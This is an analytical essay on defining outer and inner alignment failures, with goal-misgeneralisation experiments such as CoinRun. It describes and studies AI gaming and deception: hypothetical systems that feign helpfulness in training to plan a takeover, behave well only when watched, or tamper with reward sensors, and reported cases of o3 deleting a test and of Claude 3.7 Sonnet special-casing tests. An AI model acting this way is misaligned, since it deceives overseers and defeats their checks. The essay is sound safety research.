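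The reward function cannot by itself define what is acceptable. Suppose the maze agent controls a robot in a building with a blue door and several red objects.

| What the robot does | Reward for reaching a door | Would the owners accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drives to the blue door | 1 | Yes |
| Stops and waits for instructions | 0 | Yes |
| Drives to a red fire extinguisher and stays there | 0 | Probably |
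| Breaks a glass wall to reach the blue door | 1 | No |
| Drives into a person wearing a red coat | 0 | No |

No minimum reward separates the acceptable actions from the others. A minimum of 0 allows every action, and a minimum of 1 rules out waiting but allows the robot to break the wall.

So acceptability needs a standard of its own, which we can write as a function c(x, a) that is 1 if output a is acceptable on input x and 0 if it is not. The requirement is then

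$$c(x, \pi(x)) = 1 \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

This is another scoring rule that applies outside the training data. People have to supply its values, and they may disagree, for example about how a cleaning robot should treat a house of cards. It often requires less than the best action, which makes it easier to meet, but there isn't always a safe default. A robot can usually stop safely in a corridor, but a self-driving car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash.

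The causal argument also applies to c. Training on red-door mazes used neither the reward for a blue door nor the verdict on the person in the red coat. If that lack of influence rules out the reward function as a standard outside training, it also rules out acceptability. Better reasons for preferring acceptability are that it is less demanding and that it refers directly to what people can accept. For example, Alice's reward code might give +100 for driving into lava even though she does not approve of it.

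Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, rejects the idea that a loss function should represent a goal. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes the three-step strategy Turner criticises: capture what we want in a loss function, train an AI with it, and get the AI to care only about optimising it. Turner argues that each step involves either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. Turner would prefer developers to describe how they want the AI to think and explain why training with a particular loss should produce such an AI.

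On this view, a penalty for touching red balls might be useful in some training mazes because it could teach the agent to ignore colour, even though the designers don't mind it touching balls. The agent would be judged by the description of how it should think, so that description would have to apply in blue-door mazes too.

### Scores as measurements

The causal argument also concludes that a score that did not influence training should not define a failure. This conflicts with ordinary practice in machine learning, where practitioners keep a test set apart so that its labels cannot influence the model. If a network trained to tell dogs from cats labels every training picture correctly but gets half of the test pictures wrong, it has failed to learn the difference, even though the test labels played no part in its training.

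The argument about the two reward functions also applies to image labels. Suppose a second set of labels agrees with the first on every training picture but swaps "cat" and "dog" in the test set. Both sets would produce the same network, and a network that scored 90 per cent on one test set would score 10 per cent on the other. The test score is still meaningful because there is an independent reason to prefer the first set, which is that it labels dogs as dogs. For the blue door, the independent reason might be the code as written or what the programmer meant by it. The score is arbitrary where no such reason exists, as with the picture of a fox.

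The same reply applies when an engineer reverses a verdict about inner alignment by replacing the reward function. Inner alignment is a relation between the base objective and the learned optimiser's objective, so it can change when only one of them does.

Learning theory gives reasons to expect similar scores on a training set and a test set drawn from the same population. Off-distribution, as with the blue-door mazes, such reasons are weaker but not always absent. One participant in a debate about Turner's views argued that a model selected for low loss across a broad range of training environments can be expected to have low loss in others too, until there is evidence to the contrary. A thousand mazes with red doors don't cover a broad range of door colours, so this argument gives little reason to expect low loss in the blue-door mazes.

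The same participant suggested predicting what GPT-3 would write by asking what the best prediction would be *if the text came from the training distribution*, given what the model knows and how well it can reason. This is different from asking which output would have the lowest loss on the new text. For the undated White House report, by this method, we would expect a model trained on text from 2019 to write "Trump", whatever the next word really is. The loss on the actual word then measures how far off the model was.

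A score can affect the final agent if engineers act on it. If they train ten agents on red-door mazes, test them all on 100 blue-door mazes and keep the best, the blue-door scores have helped determine which agent they keep. Scores on those mazes also affect the agent if the engineers use the mazes for further training. R_door and R_red produced identical agents after the first 1,000 mazes, but if training resumes with blue doors and red balls, R_door rewards routes to the door and R_red rewards routes to the ball, so the two agents can become different.

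## How does the choice of definition change the diagnosis of a failure?

Rohin Shah gave other researchers a quiz about an AI system that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Programmers tell the system what they want and merge each pull request into the program if they judge it useful. The system gets a reward for each merge. During training, the programmers always judge correctly. After deployment, the system builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that only add pointless print statements.

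Shah told this story in two versions. One, the *unexplained takeover*, contains only the facts above. In the other, the *planned takeover*, the system noticed that it was being trained. It wrote useful pull requests to make the programmers think it was helpful, while already planning to take over the world. Shah asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers whether each version was a failure of outer or inner alignment. A majority called the unexplained takeover an outer failure, and almost everyone called the planned takeover an inner one.

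These answers are inconsistent because the planned takeover is the unexplained takeover with more detail. Anyone who is sure that the planned takeover is an inner failure should call the unexplained one either inner or ambiguous, since it may have been planned. A respondent could avoid the inconsistency by thinking the planned version very unlikely, but Shah expected most people to find it reasonably likely once they knew about the farms.

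Shah guessed that people answer "outer" when a description covers only the training process and "inner" when it covers the model's reasoning. Most misalignment failures involve both a training process that produced a bad model and a model whose reasoning leads to harm, so answering this way can't classify them as one or the other. The respondents changed their minds fairly quickly once they discussed the stories.

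### Merges or usefulness

One of the three classifications Shah considers compares objectives. The *ideal objective* is what the designers have in mind, the *design objective* is what they use to build the system, and the *revealed objective* is whatever best describes what the system does. An outer failure is a mismatch between the ideal and design objectives, and an inner failure is a mismatch between the design and revealed objectives. Hubinger and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction, but they look for the third objective inside the model instead of inferring it from behaviour.

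For the pull requests, the design objective could be either of these:

$$r_{\text{useful}} = 1 \text{ if a programmer would judge the pull request useful, and } 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

$$r_{\text{merge}} = 1 \text{ if a programmer merges the pull request, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

In training, the programmers merged exactly the useful pull requests, so both rules give the same scores. On the farm, a pointless print statement scores 0 under the usefulness rule and 1 under the merge rule. The takeover is therefore an inner failure if the objective was usefulness, and an outer failure if it was merges. This is true of both versions of the story, because the system's secret plan changes neither score.

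According to Shah, the trouble is that nobody knows what reward the company "would have" given in situations that never came up in training. An engineer could show a pull request from the farm to a programmer in an ordinary office, who would reject it, or watch the programmer on the farm, who would merge it. Both are reasonable ways to find the reward, but they give opposite answers.

One commenter preferred to define the objective by the physical process of people clicking Merge buttons, which makes both versions mainly outer failures. The commenter thought dividing failures into inner and outer was useful only when the objective is a program and people agree on its values elsewhere.

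Another writer traced the confusion to narrow tasks. Suppose an AI system that answers questions kidnaps people and makes them ask it easy ones. We could blame the reward function for not penalising kidnapping. We could also blame how the system generalised, because rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones seems a complete description of the task. The writer proposed deciding which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process. Diagnoses are consistent once that division is fixed, but two companies with identical systems could divide the responsibilities differently and so reach different diagnoses.

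### What counts as good feedback?

Under Shah's classification by generalisation, a failure is outer if the feedback on the actual training data was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the model generalised badly anyway. This does not require a reward for anything that happens on the farm, but the result depends on what "good feedback" means.

If good feedback only has to reward good outputs and not reward bad ones, both takeovers are inner failures, because the programmers approved only useful pull requests. A stricter standard also requires feedback to withhold reward from good outputs that the model chose for bad reasons. The planned takeover, which the researchers had almost unanimously called an inner failure, then becomes an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded work that the system had written to deceive them. The unexplained takeover becomes ambiguous, because the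 story does not give the system's reasons.

Even here, we still need to imagine some rewards, because feedback also has to be right about actions that the model didn't take in training. Shah's example is a pull request that leaves out a requested feature to avoid a security hole. We have to judge whether the programmers would have rewarded it, but that is a question about an ordinary office and is much easier to answer than one about a farm.

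The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *Reward Function Design* (2025) that punishing a model for lying looks the same as punishing it for getting caught. Suppose a model tells 200 lies in training, and the graders catch 180 and reward the other 20. If the model goes on to lie wherever nobody can check, this is an outer failure under Shah's test, because the graders rewarded bad outputs. If the graders catch all 200, their feedback on outputs was good, and the same later behaviour is an inner failure. In both cases, the model may have learned to avoid getting caught.

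Shah saw no clear answer to whether 20 missed lies should be enough to make the failure outer, or whether one would be enough. The test has this weakness whenever the feedback is slightly wrong and the model also generalises badly.

A commenter asked about a catastrophe that happens *during* training, with good feedback and no change in the inputs. Shah replied that one can count everything before the system starts to carry out its plan as training, and everything after as testing. The test can then be applied even if every later input repeats an earlier one, although Shah agreed that "generalisation" would be a misleading name for what went wrong.

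Shah's remaining classification sorts failures by root cause, according to whether incorrect rewards or inductive biases were *primarily* responsible. This allows for cases where both played a part, but it is hard to make precise because many failures have no single root cause.

### Ngo's tests by behaviour and by cause

The idea of a primary cause comes from Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment*, which also contains a simpler test by behaviour. Engineers train a policy until it gets high reward, then put it in a new environment without further training. Ngo distinguishes four outcomes:

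| Behaviour in the new environment | Score by the original reward function | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetent | Any | Failure of capability |
| Competent and desirable | Any | Aligned |
| Competent and undesirable | High | Outer failure, or reward misspecification |
| Competent and undesirable | Low | Inner failure, or goal misgeneralisation |

Ngo's test uses the rule reading, since it applies the original reward function to inputs outside training. But the result also depends on whether people like the behaviour. If the maze program gives no reward at blue doors because a colleague added them later, the door-seeking agent still counts as aligned under the test, since its designers are delighted with it. Ngo included this condition because it would be strange to call a policy inner misaligned when it does what people want.

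One commenter noted that the test relies on an unexplained idea of competence. "Competent" can't mean "gets high reward", because a policy with an inner failure gets low reward, and it can't mean "desirable" either. Another suggested that people call behaviour competent when it would score well on some reasonable goal they can imagine. The goal has to be reasonable because any behaviour is optimal under some reward function.

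Ngo expects the test to work when the new environment resembles the old one, as when a program trained to play Go against an AI plays a human, or when the reward is general enough to apply anyway. The most worrying failures involve policies that stay competent in very different environments. Even human judges may find many reasonable ways to extend the reward function to those environments, in which case the test has no definite answer.

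Ngo's test by cause avoids this by classifying a failure according to how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent it. Researchers might measure this with techniques that estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output. Suppose a model that writes code starts disabling security checks after deployment. If the engineers find 12 examples among 10,000 in which a grader rewarded this by mistake, and retraining with those 12 corrected removes the habit, the failure is clearly outer. If the habit survives every plausible correction, the failure comes from a strong inductive bias and is inner. Most cases will fall between these extremes, and Ngo describes the classification as rough.

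Applying the test requires information about training that outsiders seldom have. In 2025, people reported that OpenAI's model o3 lied and cheated, for instance by deleting a test from a program it was meant to fix, and many called this "reward hacking". Byrnes objected in his running notes, *steve2152's Shortform*, that these cases came from deployment, where there was no reward to hack. OpenAI might have rewarded o3 in training for answers it got by cheating. Or the training might have been cheat-proof but pushed o3 towards getting results by any means, which then generalised into cheating.

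By Ngo's test, o3's cheating would be an outer failure if training had rewarded it and an inner failure if training had not, even if o3 behaved identically in both cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that only worked for the specific tests it had to pass, and Anthropic reported that this habit came from reward hacking in training. That suggests better graders as the fix, which would not have helped if the training had already been cheat-proof.

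### Five failures compared

To apply the three readings of the base objective in the same way, let π_f be the model that failed and π_w the model that its designers wanted. The failure is outer if

$$J(\pi_f) \ge J(\pi_w),$$

where J is the base objective, and inner if the failed model scores lower. On the rule reading, the comparison uses the scoring rule on the input where the model failed. A tie counts as an outer failure, in line with Wentworth's requirement that every optimal policy be aligned.

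All five models below get a perfect score in training. The population is what the training inputs were drawn from. In the maze case, 0.1 per cent of the population has blue doors, though none came up in training. In the other cases, the population contains nothing like the situation in which the model failed. The last two columns apply Shah's generalisation test, first with feedback that only has to be right about outputs, then with feedback that must also be right about the model's reasons.

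| Failure | Rule | Population | Dataset | Feedback on outputs | Feedback on reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-seeking agent walks past a blue door | Inner | Inner | Outer | Inner | Outer |
| Unexplained takeover | Inner for usefulness, outer for merges | Outer | Outer | Inner | Unclear |
| Planned takeover | Inner for usefulness, outer for merges | Outer | Outer | Inner | Outer |
| Agent that wants the door sensor to fire sets it off by hand after training | Inner for the function, outer for the signal | Outer | Outer | Inner | Outer |
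| Agent goes to corner A only while it believes it is in training | Inner | Outer | Outer | Inner | Outer |

The dataset column and the column for feedback on outputs contradict each other in every row, but both follow from the fact that the model got a perfect score and received correct feedback. They also suggest the same remedy. On the dataset reading, the data are part of the base objective, so adding different data repairs the objective. Under Shah's test, a model that generalised badly from good feedback also needs broader data, or a training process with different inductive biases.

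In the red-door maze, the red-seeking agent does worse than the door-seeking agent both at the blue door and on the population, so the failure counts as an inner alignment failure under either definition. The agents do equally well on the dataset, so it counts as an outer alignment failure if the base objective is defined on the dataset. If the population had no blue doors, the agents would also do equally well on the population, and the failure would count as outer under that definition too.

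That change affects how the engineers can fix the failure. If 0.1 per cent of the mazes in the population have blue doors, they can draw more mazes from it. Another 5,000 would have a 99 per cent chance of including a blue door. If the population has none, drawing more will not help, so they have to build some. They could also choose a training method that favours shape over colour. The outer verdict in the last column suggests a more ambitious fix, which is to examine the agent's workings and withhold the reward whenever it approaches a door because the door is red.

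For the takeovers, the verdict in the rule column depends on whether the objective was usefulness or merges. The verdicts in the population and dataset columns don't, because neither the population nor the dataset contains a farm and the two scores agree everywhere else. If the objective was merges, the outer verdict seems to call for better feedback, even though the programmers' feedback in training was already correct. If the company excluded forced merges from its reward function and retrained on the same pull requests, it would get the same system, which is why Shah finds the classification by generalisation closer to the available remedies.

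The company could instead add simulated situations in which the system can put pressure on a programmer, and penalise it for doing so. This might work for an unexplained takeover caused by a crude habit of pursuing merges. In the planned takeover, the system might recognise the simulation and behave well. The programmers would then need a way to detect its reasons, which is the remedy given in the last column.

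**An agent that behaves well only in training** resembles the system in the planned takeover, but its reward function is a short program that gives 1 for corner A and 0 for corner B. The rule column therefore has a single verdict, which doesn't depend on what a programmer would have thought. The failure is outer in the population and dataset columns because those definitions include only episodes in which the agent went to corner A. This is why Wentworth usually classes deception as an outer failure.

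The dataset verdict holds only if the agent always knows when it is in training. If it mistakes 1 training episode in 100 for deployment, it goes to corner B in that episode and scores 0, so it averages 0.99, while an agent that always goes to corner A averages 1. The failure is then inner even on the dataset reading. Engineers could provoke such mistakes by making training episodes look like deployment, and the resulting zeros would discourage the agent from going to corner B. But this might also teach the agent to recognise training more reliably.

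Another commenter in the debate over Wentworth's proof would handle ties differently. They would call a failure outer only if training could generally not have produced an aligned model, and inner if some aligned model was also optimal but the data favoured a misaligned one. The door-seeking agent is optimal on the 1,000 training mazes, so the red-seeking agent becomes an inner failure on the dataset reading too. The commenter preferred this division because it shows whether to change the objective or the data. The drawback is that it doesn't count the objective's failure to distinguish the two agents as a fault.

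### Reward tampering

Setting off the door sensor without reaching a door is *reward tampering*, or interfering with the machinery that produces the reward. The rule column has two verdicts because the reward function and the reward signal give different results for this behaviour. Ngo's test by behaviour has the same difficulty, because the agent scores low on the original reward function and high on the tampered one. Ngo put tampering in its own category rather than in either of the others.

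The diagnosis depends on when the tampering happens. If the agent sets off the sensor by hand during training, it gets a reward for something its designers didn't want. Because that feedback was bad, the failure is outer under the generalisation test, and the engineers should protect the sensor before they continue training. If the agent first does it after training, protecting the sensor only blocks this trick. The agent's objective is still to make the sensor fire, so the engineers would have to retrain it, perhaps with mazes in which it can reach the sensor and a person scores the result.

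Ngo doubted that tampering is an important cause of bad goals. Interfering with the hardware is complicated enough that only an agent that already had bad goals would be likely to try it. One exception is an agent that learns to manipulate its human supervisors during training, but Ngo thought we could mostly treat this like any other misbehaviour.

Byrnes has treated tampering as both an inner and an outer alignment problem. *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter from his series on brain-like AI that he revised in January 2026, considers agents with a reward function, which scores what has happened, and a learned *value function*, which estimates how much reward a plan would bring. Outer alignment means that the reward agrees with the designers' intentions, and inner alignment means that the value function agrees with the reward. A value function that assigns high value to the reward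 signal itself is consistent with any history of rewards. The chapter therefore discusses *wireheading*, in which an agent hacks its own reward, among the obstacles to inner alignment. But *Reward Function Design* treats wireheading as a special case of exploiting errors in the reward function, which is an outer failure.

The chapter explains why neither category fits. If the value function predicts reward perfectly, the agent rates a plan to hack the reward highly and carries it out. If the value function underestimates the reward from hacking, the agent may leave its reward alone, but it is inner misaligned by definition. Byrnes compares this with people who avoid an addictive drug because they expect to regret taking it, even though it would trigger a large reward in the brain. Some even take medicine that blocks the drug's effect. By Byrnes's definition, these people's values have failed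 to match their reward. By Ngo's test, however, an agent that declined to hack its reward would be aligned because its behaviour is desirable.

Better inner alignment is therefore not always an improvement for such agents. Byrnes recommends judging each change to the value function by whether it brings the agent closer to what the designers intended. A change that makes hacking look more attractive makes the value function better at predicting the reward, but designers should still prevent it.

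### Should researchers sort failures this way?

Shah concluded that they should not, except in clear cases. One is the boat in the video game CoastRunners that scored points by spinning in circles instead of racing, which is an outer failure; another is CoinRun, a game in which an agent learned the wrong goal, which is an inner one. Many other failures fit neither category cleanly. Shah thought the two ideas were more useful for structuring a plan to build an aligned system:

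1. Decide what counts as good feedback.
2. Build a process that gives such feedback on any situation and action.
3. Look for new situations in which the system would act badly, and fix the problem by training on them or by changing the system's inductive biases.

Building the feedback process roughly corresponds to outer alignment, and searching for new situations to inner alignment. But the match depends on the definition of good feedback. If that definition covers the system's reasons, checking whether the system is deceiving people is part of building the feedback process, although researchers have traditionally counted it as inner alignment. Shah preferred to avoid both terms and talk directly about the quality of the feedback, the range of the training data, and what the model knows that its overseers don't.

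Plans don't have to follow the division either. A commenter on a related post pointed out that a kind of failure can be worth worrying about even if nobody tries to prevent it directly. For example, AI control researchers try to keep models with bad objectives from causing harm, without first giving them good ones.

Byrnes defends the distinction between outer and inner failures for rewards that depend only on outward behaviour. Under such rewards, a system can become badly motivated in two ways. The failure is outer if the system got a reward in training for doing the wrong thing, and inner if it got a reward for doing the right thing for the wrong reasons. Both takeovers are inner failures by this test, since the system never got a reward in training for an action that the programmers didn't want.

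The test can also help engineers decide what to change. If the reward already matches the designers' wishes about behaviour, replacing it with another reward for behaviour can only introduce errors, so the engineers should change something else, such as the training environment. Shah replied that this is the generalisation test with feedback on outputs, and that most real failures will be a complicated mixture. That is a good objection to using the test to label failures after the fact, but a mixture still contains wrong actions that earned a reward, and engineers can look for and correct them.

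The defence covers most current training. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, another of Byrnes's posts, counts both game scores and reward models trained on examples of good and bad behaviour as rewards that depend only on behaviour. Byrnes expects such rewards to produce dangerously misaligned systems if developers use them to build brain-like general AI, and hopes for rewards that also depend on what a system is thinking. For rewards that also depend on thinking, he accepts that the distinction sometimes breaks down. If a tool could detect that a useful pull request was part of a plan to deceive the programmers, rewarding the request anyway would be a mistake in the feedback, and the planned takeover would become an outer failure. Ngo regards this shift as progress, because errors in feedback are easier to see and correct than a model's hidden tendencies.

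## What do experiments show when several objectives fit the same training data?

The red-seeking agent is imaginary, but researchers have trained real agents that behave much like it. The best-known one plays CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall. Throughout training, touching the coin therefore coincided with reaching the end of the level.

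For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place. The agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the enemies. The researchers counted this as a failure because they still judged the agent by the training reward, which depends only on the coin. They called it *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

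An agent that ignores coins will still run into some by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Their agent reached the coin more often than that, so the coin apparently had some influence on it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022) repeated the experiment at DeepMind with ten training runs. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

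### How many training levels have to separate the goals?

More levels with the coin at the end would not have helped because, as Skalse and colleagues explain, both goals fit any number of such levels. When Langosco and colleagues instead placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, goal misgeneralisation became much rarer, and it became rarer still as that percentage increased. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of each level, and the resulting agents could find coins anywhere.

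On the dataset reading, adding those 2 per cent of levels changes the base objective. An agent that missed the coin in all of them would average 9.8, while one that always reached it would average 10. Without those levels, the two agents would score the same. If an agent trained with them still ran past coins, the failure would be inner rather than outer.

An agent may not learn the intended goal even when that goal scores best in training. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese in the test, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained mice with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, so that going to the corner didn't always lead to the cheese. These mice still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

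### Keys, shields and a bad guide

In the game *keys and chests*, the agent walks through a maze, picks up keys and uses one key to open each chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where finding keys was the main difficulty. They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, keeping the reward the same. The agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, at the edge of the screen.

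Collecting spare keys is a failure only if rewards are discounted. Without a discount, an agent that eventually opens every chest gets the same total reward however many keys it picks up first. Training used a discount of 0.999 per step, so a detour of 100 steps reduces the value of every later chest by just under 10 per cent. Chasing the inventory is a failure either way, because the remaining chests stay closed.

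Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in a game called Monster Gridworld. The agent gets +1 for eating an apple and −1 for meeting a monster, unless it is carrying a shield, which destroys the monster. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps and tested it on episodes of 200. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so shields are very useful then. Later in the test episodes, the agent had often destroyed all the monsters, but it kept collecting shields and ate fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

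The two goals did not coincide perfectly here. The short-episode agent was rewarded for apples in training and never for shields, so its data contained evidence about which mattered. An agent that always preferred shields would have missed a few apples in the rare moments without monsters and scored slightly below the best possible in training, so its later behaviour is an inner failure even on the dataset reading.

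Another of DeepMind's examples used an agent that a different team had trained for its own purposes, whereas Monster Gridworld and keys and chests were built to produce failures. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode. It is rewarded for visiting a correct sphere and penalised for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the route. In the test, Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with one that always chose a wrong order. The agent still followed it and scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

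This agent also receives its latest reward as an input, so it saw a negative reward after every wrong sphere. Both the reward function and the reward signal penalised its behaviour. But training had stopped, and the agent had not learned to abandon a partner when its rewards were negative.

### Two definitions of goal misgeneralisation

An agent that runs into a wall and stays there also earns little reward, but nobody would say that it was pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues separate the two cases by asking which of two models better explains the behaviour. The *agent* model assumes that the system is pursuing some reward function R. The *device* model assumes that it is following some fixed rule d, without a goal. Each model averages over many possibilities, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand:

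$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

Here τ is a test trajectory, and the η terms are the prior weights. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its test reward is low and p_agt is greater than p_dev on average.

The researchers checked this definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They used simple hand-written programs rather than trained networks to imitate four kinds of behaviour. In the results below, a lower number in the middle columns means the model explains the behaviour better.

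| Behaviour on the grid | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, which is in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders randomly until it meets a path it has memorised | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test distinguishes a wrong goal from a lack of skill, but its result depends on which goals and devices it includes. The devices in this check could react only to the type of square directly ahead. None was a table listing the right move for every square, though such a table would produce the same direct routes as the second program without containing a goal. According to the paper, the calculation quickly becomes impractical for a game as complex as CoinRun.

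The definition also leaves open what counts as low reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers one possible standard, which compares an agent's performance with what would happen if nobody deployed it. Anything below that baseline is detrimental, but not necessarily catastrophic, as when a robot knocks over a vase. By this standard, a CoinRun agent that misses the coin does no harm, because doing nothing also earns 0, but the agent that follows a bad guide does worse than nothing. Measuring this requires a reward for every state the environment could reach, and the paper takes that reward from the designer's preferences, not from the training program.

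Shah and colleagues give a definition that also applies outside reinforcement learning. They write the training score as s(f, D_train), where f is the model and D_train the data, so the same scoring function can be applied to test data instead. A model has a *capability* if people can quickly tune it to do a task well, compared with training a model from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation then has three conditions in the test setting:

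- the model has the capabilities it would need for the intended goal
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal

Suppose the red-seeking agent's camera cannot detect blue. The agent walks competently to a red ball and receives no reward, which counts as goal misgeneralisation under the definition by Langosco and colleagues. Under the DeepMind definition, this is a capability failure, because quick tuning would not let the agent find a blue door.

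The DeepMind definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal or search for ways to achieve it. A model's behaviour may also be consistent with several goals at once, and with different goals in different settings, so the model may have no single behavioural objective to compare with the base objective in all of them.

Both definitions require a score in the test setting. If the base objective covered only the training levels, the CoinRun agent's behaviour would not count as a failure under either definition.

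### Training on the worst levels

If a few unusual levels can teach an agent the right goal, a training method could look for such levels and use them more often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), begins by defining what the method should look for. Let V^R(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ under the true reward function R, and let R̃ be a proxy for it. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

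$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

An environment is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best true return. A maze with only a red door is non-distinguishing, while one with a blue door and a red ball is distinguishing. A maze with a blue door and nothing red is also distinguishing, because all routes, including those that avoid the door, are equally good under a proxy that rewards only red things.

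Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy can lose nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops at a policy whose average return is within some ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no greater than ε, the policies training might return include one that pursues the proxy in deployment. For example, if 0.1 per cent of mazes have blue doors and training can stop at any policy within 1 per cent of the best average, it can produce the red-seeking agent.

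Their alternative is to train for low *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

*Minimax regret* selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all levels. In the earlier example, the door-seeking agent has a 2 per cent chance of getting lost in any maze, while the red-seeking agent never gets lost.

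| Agent | Average score with 0.1% blue doors | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Door-seeking | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Red-seeking | 0.999 | 1 |

The average favours the red-seeking agent, and minimax regret favours the door-seeking one. If the base objective is the criterion by which training selects a model, minimax regret is a base objective that none of the three readings quite describes. It needs a scoring rule and a set of levels but no weights, so someone has to decide whether levels with blue doors belong in the set, but not how common they are.

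A policy's largest regret is within ε of the minimum if and only if its average return on every distribution over the set is within ε of the best possible for that distribution. This is close to the definition of robust alignment as agreement across distributions, but it concerns returns, not a mesa-objective. The proof assumes that the policy can tell which level it is in. If it can't, as with the two patients whose scans look identical, there may be no policy that is best in every level, and the guarantee is weaker.

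In practice, a program called an adversary estimates the agent's regret in many levels and keeps choosing those where regret is high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, using three games in which a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 maze. In one, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and in another it is usually on a dish. The third is a version of keys and chests that usually has 3 keys and 10 chests, but has 10 keys and 3 chests in the test. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained agents with none. They used the true goal as the reward throughout training and testing.

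Ordinary training produced the wrong goal in the corner game and in keys and chests until about 10 per cent of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish game 1 per cent was enough, and in CoinRun 2 per cent was, so there is evidently no general threshold. Every regret-based method trained agents to find the cheese in the corner game at 1 per cent, and some did so at lower shares. The best combination, which edited high-regret levels to make similar ones and calculated each level's best possible return exactly, was robust in all three games at every share above zero.

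For most real tasks, nobody can calculate the best possible return. When the adversary had to estimate it from the agent's past results, the editing method did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests environment. An agent rarely does well by chance in a level with few chests, so the adversary underestimated how much the agent could gain there.

When no levels distinguished the objectives, the methods worked only if the edits could create some that did. The proof covers every level in the set, but an agent can learn only from the levels it encounters during training.

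The method also relies on correct scores in those levels, an assumption the paper states. With Alice's faulty reward of +100 for lava, a robot that avoided lava would have high regret on every map that contained it. The adversary would look for such maps and train the robot to drive into the lava.

### What the agent has inside

The CoinRun agent has two connected networks. The actor chooses moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come, which helps to train the actor. Langosco and colleagues measured the critic's estimates for 950 images from the game. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them.

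They then made the wall at the end of the level passable. If the actor had been maximising the critic's estimate, it would have stopped at the wall, where that estimate was highest. It went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The actor moved right, although the reward depended on the coin and the critic's estimates depended on the wall.

Until this test, "go to the wall" and "go right" had explained the agent's behaviour equally well. A model's behaviour in a test can therefore be as ambiguous about its goal as its behaviour in training was, and each new test rules out only some of the candidate goals.

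These results can all be explained without a mesa-objective. A network could finish CoinRun levels with rules such as "move right" and "jump when something is in the way", without comparing plans. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and Shah and colleagues do not assume it. The experiments are evidence about behavioural objectives. To show that one of the agents was a mesa-optimiser, researchers would have to find a search process inside its network and identify the criterion that search used.

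### Who chose the right goal?

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe the goal in CoinRun as correctly specified because the agent gets a reward if and only if it collects the coin. The program does work this way, but in the original training levels a successful agent also got a reward if and only if it reached the end.

Suppose the game's designers had wanted an agent that finishes levels, and had used the coin only to mark the finish. Every training reward would have been the same, so they would have trained the same agent. In a test that rewarded reaching the end, that agent would have generalised very well, and one that stopped at a coin halfway would have failed. The experiment shows that training left the choice between the two goals open. It can't show that the coin was the base objective, because the researchers decided that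 when they wrote the test reward.

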